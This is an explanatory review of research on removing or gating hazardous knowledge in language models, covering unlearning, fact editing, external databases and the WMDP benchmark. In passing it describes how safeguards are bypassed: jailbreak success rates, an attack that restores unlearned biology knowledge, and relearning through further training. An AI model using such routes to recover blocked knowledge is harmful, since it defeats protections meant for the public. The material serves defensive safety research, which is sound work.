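# Can dangerous knowledge be blocked inside a language model? The limits of deleting or gating stored facts

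## What is knowledge blocking, and what is it meant to prevent?

Knowledge blocking means deleting or switching off chosen facts or subjects in a language model's stored knowledge so that the model cannot use them. The subjects are mostly parts of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or break into a system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that those models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Knowledge blocking targets the knowledge a model draws on, rather than restricting what it writes as the usual safeguards do.

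### How a language model comes to hold facts

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units ("neurons") with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and a large model has billions of these numbers. Developers train the network on one task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, write down the standard quantity that this training drives down:

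L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x₁ … xₜ for the text so far, and p for the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Better predictions make L smaller. A network that puts a high probability on "Ajaccio" after the words "Napoleon was born in" has a lower L than one that does not, so facts end up in the weights as a by-product of predicting text. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights alone, without a document in its input.

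Facts are usually thought to be stored in a model's feed-forward layers. Most leading models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) compared the two in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by cancelling one or the other for ten consecutive layers at the end of a subject's name. It measured the rate at which the model's internal representation of the subject yielded true attributes of it. Cancelling the early MLPs cut this rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, accordingly treat the feed-forward layers as the primary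 carriers of factual recall.

Ravfogel and colleagues, however, trained small transformers on artificial facts and found that the facts were stored in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each name, while the MLP only selected the attribute being asked about. When they froze the MLP and gave it suitable new embeddings, it worked immediately on a different set of facts. This was a toy setting, and it doesn't overturn the GPT-2 result, but it suggests that sometimes there may be no particular neurons that hold a given fact. This is separate from the possibility that facts and reasoning share the same weights.

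The alternative is an external memory, a database outside the weights that the model queries while it writes. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) use Napoleon as an example in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. That he had a mother and was born in some place on some date is common knowledge, which is true of everybody and belongs in the weights. His actual birthplace is specific knowledge, which goes into the database as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. They leave the looked-up values out of the training loss L, so the model isn't trained to memorise them. When the finished model needs the birthplace, it emits a query, the database returns "Ajaccio", and the model continues writing.

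This design need not reduce accuracy. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor with a more flexible search. The paper reports that a model with only 360 million parameters, together with its database, scores about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-verified, a test of short factual questions.

Zhang and colleagues also list contextual memory, meaning the text in the model's current input. Developers do not control all of this text, since users write much of it.

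### Three ways to block a fact

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot tell anyone where Napoleon was born. To block only that fact, the developer needs a separable memory, which is a part of the system that holds knowledge and that they can remove or disable without retraining the rest.

When a model stores facts in an external memory, the obvious way to block one permanently is to delete its entry, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. Zhao and colleagues present this as a simple database operation that requires no further training. Deletion can also work without a database. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers biology knowledge from Wikipedia into designated parameters inside the network, which a developer can then remove.

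Gating leaves the knowledge in the model but switches it off for some users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules beside the main MLP in each layer, one module per subject, and direct the training on each subject mostly into its own module. Such a model could have a module for French history that is on for historians and off for everyone else. The modules they built from real data cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Gating is coarser than deleting one entry, since switching off the French history module blocks Napoleon's battles and marriages along with his birthplace. It is appealing for dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends, because a provider can make that knowledge available to a vaccine researcher and withhold it from strangers. Databases can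 be gated too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that a provider could open databases of dual-use knowledge to trusted users only.

The third way is data filtering, which removes chosen texts from the training data before the model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dual-use biology, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering out Napoleon's birthplace would mean finding every document that mentions it, including travel guides to Corsica and quiz books. The developer also has to decide how much related material to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares a weak filter, which removes only Wikipedia's biology articles, with a strict one that also removes those on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

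Filtering also provides the standard for judging the other two methods. That standard is the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the material to be removed. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines success as coming as close as possible to the baseline produced by the same training procedure. Retraining for every removal is expensive. Roland and colleagues call separately trained, filtered models a gold standard for access control, but five groups of users with different permissions would need five training runs.

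This definition specifies which documents the model did not see, but not which answers it gets wrong. If a model that never read a statement of Napoleon's birthplace still answers "Ajaccio", then a removal can be flawless by this definition and leave the answer available.

### Why refusal is not enough

Developers already have easier ways to stop a model from answering. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Output classifiers are separate programs that scan what the model writes and stop it if it looks harmful. Both can keep a user from seeing "Ajaccio", but they leave it in the weights. Roland and colleagues object that the capability stays intact, so a determined user can still elicit it.

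The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts, even though safeguards had improved over the year. Users can also obtain harmful outputs in some cases by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Knowledge blocking is appealing because it would make jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) pointless, however they were worded. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that even after a successful jailbreak, an unlearned model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants.

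Shankar and colleagues distinguish three results of unlearning that look alike from the outside. In behavioural suppression, the model stops answering normal questions about the knowledge but still holds it. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but still partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the knowledge, and none of the families of unlearning methods they reviewed achieves this. Much of the interest in separable memory comes from this failure. Since facts are so hard to remove from ordinary weights, it may be better to store them somewhere removable from the start.

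### Hosted models and open-weight models

The value of any of these methods depends on who has the weights.

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users only exchange text with it. Gating makes sense here because the developer controls access. Li and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the public gets the unlearned model while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original under strict guidelines. Someone then has to verify who the approved users are and what they intend, which they compare to banks' "know your customer" checks. The developer can also monitor use and correct mistakes later.

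An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A gate offers no protection here, because the gated module comes with the file and the new owner can turn it back on. The developer could remove the module before release, but that would be deletion, not gating. Deletion is also harder to make last in an open model than in one kept on a server, because the new owner can train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues note that others have consistently undone earlier attempts at tamper-resistant models within several hundred steps of additional training, sometimes fewer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own unlearning method does not stop people from relearning hazardous material in open models. The developer also cannot recall or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

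The Second Key Update estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by less than a year, which is too small a gap to assume that they are safer.

### WMDP: how researchers measure the result

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge reports results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their paper lists 4,157 questions in one version. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a set of 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

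A harmless question in the same format would ask for Napoleon's birthplace and offer Ajaccio, Bastia, Calvi and Corte as options A to D. A program takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing gives about 25%. Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model lost only 1.5 points overall, but its scores dropped a lot in virology and computer security, which are closely related to the removed subjects.

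A score near 25% therefore counts as success on this benchmark, but it can't establish that the model is safe, because the questions are deliberate stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material instead. There is some evidence that the stand-ins work. The WMDP team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models' accuracy on those was similar to their accuracy on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring about the choice of topics but less so about the question format, which both sets share.

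The multiple-choice format has real problems. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, with no knowledge of biology. A model that is ignorant of the subject but good at tests should therefore score well above 25%, and a score of exactly 25% could be a sign of damage rather than ignorance. Their own comparison fits this suspicion. On a subset of questions chosen to resist guessing, filtered models, which had never trained on the material, scored somewhat higher (worse) than models that had learned it and then gone through "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a network's internal processing of harmful text. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model had no options to compare, the filtered models scored lowest.

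A low score can also be due purely to suppression, meaning the model still holds the knowledge but doesn't use it in its answers. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack by Łucki and colleagues that changed none of an unlearned model's weights but raised its score on the biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology questions test factual knowledge related to biological risk, but do not directly test the capability to cause harm, which may also require abilities such as working with images and using tools. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They consider a low score more informative, because such a model likely lacks the knowledge it would need. That conclusion is reasonable,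 provided that the low score reflects missing knowledge.

### The argument and its three premises

Why should blocking a list of facts stop a model from producing hazardous content? Spelled out, and taking for granted that someone can list the hazardous facts at all, the argument needs three premises:

1. The dangerous knowledge sits in the separable part of the system, and only there.
2. Nothing else in the system can rebuild it.
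3. Nobody can bring it back from outside.

If all three hold, the model cannot supply the knowledge, whatever the user types. Any one can fail while the other two hold, and the Napoleon example shows how.

In the first case, the developer deletes the database entry for Napoleon's birthplace, but during training the model also read a sentence about Ajaccio that nobody had marked as a fact for the database. Training stored the birthplace in the model's weights, so the model answers without querying the database.

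Suppose Napoleon's birthplace is no longer in the model's weights or the database. The database still has his date of birth, 15 August 1769, and his mother's name, Letizia Bonaparte. If another entry places her in Ajaccio on that day, the model can infer that he was born there, because a child is born wherever the mother is. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete one of these other entries, even though each is harmless on its own.

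The third premise can fail even for a model that meets the first two perfectly. A user can paste an encyclopedia article into the prompt, or the model can find the article itself with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the biology knowledge, performed well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The host of a model can reduce this risk, for instance by withholding the search tool or screening what users paste in. Nobody can do that for a copy on someone else's computer, where the owner can also train the missing material back into the weights.

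## Are facts stored apart from reasoning in an ordinary language model?

Knowledge blocking requires the dangerous knowledge to be stored in a removable part of the system, and an ordinary language model has no such part. Its developer trains one network on everything at once, and the weights that help it recall Napoleon's birthplace may also help it follow a sentence or add two numbers. To delete the birthplace, the developer first has to find the weights that store it. Researchers have had some success at separating facts from reasoning in bulk, but they have not shown how to find the weights that hold only one particular fact. This difficulty is a large part of why designers turned to separable memories.

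### Locating and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same sentence three times. In the first run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent the tower's name, so the model will probably get the city wrong. The third run has the same noise, but they copy one internal state back in from the first run. The effect of that state is

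p("Seattle" | noise, state restored) − p("Seattle" | noise)

A large value means the restored state carried information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

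If that is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one MLP. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A vector that stands for the subject (the key, k\*) goes in, and a vector that stands for what the model recalls about it (the value, v\*) comes out. ROME gets the key by averaging the MLP's activity over several short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, and writes the pair into the matrix:

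W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now stores the new fact. C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and is used to keep the change small for all other subjects.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true fact with a false one, the false answer became more probable than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. Facts about similar subjects mostly remained intact. The model preferred the right answer for 75.4% of them, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still made its earlier mistake of calling another physicist, Robert Millikan, an astronomer.

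ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" would not change "The emperor born in Ajaccio was Napoleon", which would need a second edit. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts in one operation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered 96.7% of the edited questions as intended after 10,000 MEMIT edits. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model scored 21.0%, below the 26.4% it scored with no editing.

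Both methods were built to replace facts, but they can also remove them. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe replacing the answer with the marker that ends a text, so that a model given "Napoleon was born in" stops writing. However, large numbers of edits interfere with neighbouring facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, drawing on 2,000 facts, and found that accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated.

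### Changing a fact without finding it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that facts are stored where causal tracing had located them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J produced correctly, tracing each fact and then trying to edit it at nine different layers. If the trace shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layer where the trace is strongest.

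The strength of the trace at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits at layer 6 still averaged 99% of the largest possible improvement.

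Hase and colleagues then changed the task in ways that should have made localisation more useful. One variant involved erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and another closely imitated causal tracing. The traces were clearly related to editing success only in the variant that imitated causal tracing, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose one.

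An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. This hardly matters to a developer correcting an outdated fact, but it is a serious problem for deletion because the original fact may still be in the weights. The edited model may also still hold other facts that imply the old one.

### Removing memorised material in bulk

A less ambitious approach is to set aside individual facts and test whether memorised material as a whole uses different parts of the weights from general skills. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, takes this approach.

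The unit of analysis is a direction in weight space, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Curvature measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move along a direction. For the loss on a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a slight change in the weights is enough to stop the model from reciting the passage correctly. When the loss is averaged over many texts, these directions become nearly flat, because each memorised passage depends on its own directions, and moving along one of them ruins that passage but leaves thousands of other texts unaffected. A direction that nearly every text relies on, perhaps for grammar, stays curved in the average. Memorised material is therefore likely to be stored in the flat directions.

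Computing the curvature exactly is out of the question for a large model, because the matrix involved has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation for each weight matrix:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

The matrix A describes how the inputs to the weight matrix vary together over a sample of text, and G does the same for the gradients at its output (the signals that training uses to adjust weights). Each eigenvector uᵢ of G, paired with an eigenvector vⱼ of A, gives one direction uᵢvⱼᵀ in the weights, whose curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ. The researchers ranked all directions by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The procedure needs no list of things to forget, although they used some known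 memorised passages to choose the layers.

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that trains on a list of passages to forget did nearly as well on passages of the listed kind, but the model could still recite 60.0% of the quotations. The edit also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 19.04 to 22.84.

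The effect on other abilities is the interesting part. Merullo and colleagues report how much of the original performance the edited model kept:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

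The second and third rows give the best evidence that facts and reasoning can be separated. The edited model could still find an answer in a passage, but its performance fell more when it had to supply the answer without one. It continued to do well on logical tasks, even those involving an invented language whose rules it could only have learned from the prompt.

Editing the model to remove memorised material also damaged its arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* suggests that the model may rely on memorised sums, much as people doing mental arithmetic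 rely on multiplication tables they learned by heart. Merullo and colleagues also consider that precise calculation could need specialised machinery that few texts use. Their method would measure similarly low curvature in either case, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

Factual recall declines for a similar reason. The fact that Paris is the capital of France can be stated in many ways, but it is narrow knowledge that only texts about that subject draw on. The size of the decline depends heavily on how often a fact comes up. For common types of fact, such as the largest city in a country, accuracy changed by a few points at most. For the rarest type, the names of company chief executives, it fell by 78% relative to the original.

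This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, which is mostly specialised and so probably fairly rare. But the edit cannot target particular rare facts. It would remove obscure chemistry along with facts about obscure chief executives, as well as some of the model's ability to add. The model would still keep most of its performance on questions answered from memory. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect memorised data to resurface after further training.

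Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about choosing what goes. They accept that MLP layers support reasoning as well as storage, since changing those weights affected reasoning in their own experiments, but they suspect that different keys and values within a layer do the different jobs. Their method looks for a change Δ to the weights that does this:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

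K_w contains the keys of the unwanted facts and K the keys of everything the layer handles. Δ should change the layer's output as much as possible for the unwanted facts while keeping its total effect on all inputs below a small limit β. They tested this on up to 332,036 facts from Wikipedia and report more thorough removal than rival methods, with reasoning preserved "to a reasonable extent". That is good evidence that a developer can suppress listed facts in bulk with tolerable damage to reasoning, but the model's answers alone cannot show whether the facts have left the weights.

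In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to forget which countries 15 cities are in, unless the prompt supplied the answer. Its unaided recall fell from 100% to zero. To check whether the facts remained inside the model, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to identify them at layer 20. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the level expected from guessing. Peng and colleagues concede that the facts may persist in other layers, or in a form that such a simple probe cannot read. The test covered only 15 facts in one very small model, so it is weak evidence that facts are stored cleanly apart from reasoning.

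### Unlearning a finished model

Unlearning methods mostly do without a map of where facts are. The best known is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method with which Li and colleagues brought Zephyr-7B close to guessing on WMDP. It takes a finished model and trains it a little further on two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to be removed, and the retain set is ordinary text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write out the quantity that this training drives down, which in slightly simplified form is:

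L_RMU = Σ_forget ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ_retain ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_old(t) is the original model's internal state at token t, and M_new(t) is the state of the model in training. The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets its length. The first sum pulls the model's state towards this vector on text about the unwanted subject. The second keeps its state on ordinary text close to what it was, and α sets the balance between them. If the forget set were about Napoleon, his name would come to produce something like noise, with nothing useful for the later layers to process. Text about gardening should be processed as before.

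This formula does not refer to the weights that hold the facts. It only requires a scrambled state on certain texts, which a model could produce by detecting the subject and scrambling its own processing, with the facts still in place.

RMU also doesn't transfer reliably to other models. Atil and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored each by multiplying a measure of forgetting on WMDP by a measure of retained general knowledge, both corrected for guessing. A perfect score is 1, and a model without unlearning scores about 0.3 because it already gets some WMDP questions wrong. RMU raised Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but it left Llama3.1-8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30, and raised Olmo3-7B only from 0.27 to 0.28. Tuning may explain part of this, since they found that the best value of α varies a lot between models.

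### How much comes back after further training

The attack by Łucki and colleagues, which restored an unlearned model's biology score without altering its weights, suggests that the knowledge often remains even when RMU lowers the score. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this more directly in 2024. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place. They applied an unlearning method to all of these facts, retrained the model on some, and tested it on the rest. Since the retrained facts give no clue to the others, if the other answers come back, they must still have been in the weights.

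Deeb and Roger tested several unlearning methods on facts that models had learned during their original training. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and measured accuracy on the rest. With every method, that accuracy was well over half of what it had been before unlearning. They judged the methods to be much closer to refusal training than to removing the facts.

The fourth collection consisted of randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model after its original training. At first, retraining seemed to recover these too, but the list contained duplicate names with different dates. Once the researchers corrected it, retraining recovered nothing. It is unclear whether this is because the birthdays were artificial or because the model learned them late. Either way, the many tests that use invented facts may make unlearning look better than it is.

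### Do unlearning methods change the right weights?

In an ordinary model, nobody can check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that hold a fact, because nobody knows which weights those are. Using a localisation method to find them would be circular. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance which weights would hold the facts.

Researchers continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a person's email address or birth city could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The researchers then used three of the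 groups as the material to forget and the other three as the material to keep.

An unlearning method that finds the right weights should change the forget groups' weights more than others. Localisation precision is the probability that the method changed a random weight from the forget groups more than a random weight from outside them, by whichever measure of change favours the method. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three existing methods was SimNPO, which trains on the unwanted answers as examples of what to avoid. It scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, did no better, even when the researchers counted only the parts of the network that it edits.

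For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a very simple unlearning method the list of correct weights and let it change only those. It scored 0.915, and the model forgot slightly more than with SimNPO while keeping more of its general ability. They then trained all the unlearned models further, on different invented people, and checked whether the forgotten email addresses resurfaced. Many did after AlphaEdit and MemFlex (the third existing method), and some did after SimNPO. The fewest resurfaced after the method that used the list.

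More precise deletion is not always more permanent, however. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this further training as well as the method that was given the facts' location, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The setup is also artificial. An ordinary model doesn't scatter a group of facts over a random 5% of its weights, and the facts are invented. Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove, which makes the leaks more worrying, if anything.

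### Would a better objective help?

RMU dates from 2024, and Atil and colleagues think its weaknesses could be faults of its particular formula. They argue that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems that need different objectives. For knowledge, they modify RMU to compare only the directions of internal states, ignoring their lengths, and to adjust α automatically during training instead of keeping it fixed.

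The new version had a higher combined score than RMU on Mistral (0.43 against 0.40), Qwen (0.33 against 0.30) and Olmo (0.35 against 0.28). But it scored 0.00 on Llama, almost certainly because the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Even its best score is far below 1. Because the scores are based on the models' answers, they also don't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

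Better objectives help somewhat. SimNPO, a refined objective, came close to the informed method at forgetting. But the informed method still did better overall with one of the crudest objectives, which raises the loss on the unwanted material and lowers it on the rest, because it used a list of where the facts were stored. This suggests that knowing the location of the facts matters more than refining the objective. No developer has such a list for a model trained in the ordinary way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in such a model may not have a narrow location at all. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to particular parameters or modules during training.

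## Does deleting an entry from an external memory remove the fact?

A developer who keeps facts in a database doesn't have to search a network's weights for them. The entry for Napoleon's birthplace, for example, is a line of text that anyone with access can read and delete. The clearest test case is the Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), a database design by Zhao and colleagues. Deleting an entry usually stops the model from giving the answer, but it often fails when another entry gives the same answer in different words. It is also unclear how much of the fact remains in the weights.

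LMLMs differ from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many chatbots use. A RAG system adds relevant documents to the prompt of a model that has already memorised facts during ordinary training. Deleting a document does not remove what the model memorised.

### How facts move from the text to the database

The design was first called the Large Memory Language Model. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) changed "Large" to "Limited" in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The new name fits better because the aim is to limit what the weights store.

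The researchers trained their models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in which the facts had been marked. This was far too much text to mark by hand, so they had GPT-4o annotate 1,000 documents. GPT-4o processed each passage as a whole, so it sometimes marked a fact that nothing earlier in the text pointed to. A model generating text from left to right would have no basis for looking up such a fact. To filter out these annotations, the researchers discarded the 10% that a second, deliberately undertrained model predicted least well. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining examples and used it to annotate the whole corpus.

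Each annotation has the form (entity, relation) → value and comes just before the words that state the fact:

Napoleon was born in {Napoleon, birthplace → Ajaccio} Ajaccio.

The braces stand for special markers that open and close a lookup. The same annotations make up the database, which has 54.6 million entries.

The model then trains on the annotated text with one change to the usual loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

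The factor mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for every other token. The "Ajaccio" inside the braces therefore adds nothing to the loss. The "Ajaccio" after the braces does count, but the model can predict it by copying the one inside. So training teaches the model when to query the memory, what to query for, and how to use the returned value.

When the finished model outputs a query, a small separate model turns it into a vector, and a search program finds the database entry whose vector is most similar. If the best similarity score is below 0.6, the lookup returns the word "unknown" instead of a value.

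This search tolerates inexact wording, because the database has 8.5 million different relation labels and the model's query may not match the one the annotator chose. When Zhao and colleagues restricted their 382-million-parameter model to queries that exactly match an entry, its FactScore fell from 31.9% to 23.5%. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. Inexact search improves accuracy, but it complicates deletion, because a query for a deleted entry can still find a similar one.

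Masking cannot keep a fact out of the weights if the annotator misses it, and even a marked fact can partly get in. The loss still covers the entity and the relation in each query, so a relation such as "Corsican birthplace" would teach the model that the person was born in Corsica, even if the town is masked. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

### A forgetting test with invented authors

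To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The model must forget 5% of this material and keep the rest. TOFU then compares it with a model that never trained on the 5%, a small-scale version of the retrained baseline. A statistical test checks whether the two models respond differently to questions about the forgotten authors. Researchers count the forgetting as successful if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning that the test found no clear difference.

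For this experiment the researchers adapted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, to use lookups. Deleting the authors' entries was enough to pass the test without reducing the model's general ability. NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers, reduced that ability.

This result supports deletion, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers assumed that the database fully represented the invented material, and the facts were new to the model when fine-tuning began. A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't establish that two models are the same, since a test can miss a small difference. And because the benchmark evaluates the answers as a whole, it can't identify the source of a surviving answer.

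### Searching without a written query

Feldman and colleagues replaced the fixed (entity, relation) → value format with free text. When their model, Co-LMLM (continuous-query LMLM), emits the marker that opens a lookup, the program searches the database using a vector, the model's internal state at that point, instead of a written query. The search returns a short piece of text copied from a document.

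The internal state has to work as a search query, so the model needs extra training. Annotators pair each marked fact with a question that it answers, such as "Where was Napoleon born?" The model reads both the document and the question, and training pulls the two resulting vectors together:

ℓ = −log [ exp(f·q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ / τ) ]

Here f is the vector at the marked fact, q is the vector for its own question, and the qₖ are the vectors for all the questions in the same training batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss penalises other questions whose vectors are close to f. The loss ℓ is small when f is much closer to its own question than to the others. Training minimises ℓ, the same loss computed from question to fact, and the usual next-token loss, which again leaves out the marked facts.

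The new search is much more accurate. On PopQA questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, a Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters scored 46.5%, while an improved version of the original LMLM with the same size and training corpus scored 26.6%. Co-LMLM also passed the TOFU test when the researchers deleted the entries for the authors it was supposed to forget. The deletion required no further training and did not reduce the model's general ability.

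However, deleting a single fact may take more work in Co-LMLM than in the original design. Co-LMLM creates an entry for every place in the corpus where the annotator marked a fact, which produced about 240 million entries for Wikipedia, compared with 145 million in the improved LMLM. If 50 articles mention Napoleon's birthplace, the memory may hold 50 entries for it. Each entry points to its source document, but its readable text may be only "Ajaccio", and its key is a vector that people can't read. To find all 50, a developer would have to check the source documents or run many test queries.

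### Lookup tables inside the network

Other recent designs put a lookup table in the network itself. The best known is Engram, which *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) explains that Engram uses the last few tokens of the text to fetch learned vectors from a table.

There are far too many possible token sequences to give each its own row. *Memory Grafting* (2026) describes the solution, which is to assign rows with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number:

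e = E[φ(g)]

A hash function φ maps the sequence g to a row of the table E, and e is the vector in that row. Engram does this lookup with several hash functions at once and joins the resulting vectors. The model's current internal state then determines how much of the joined result to let through.

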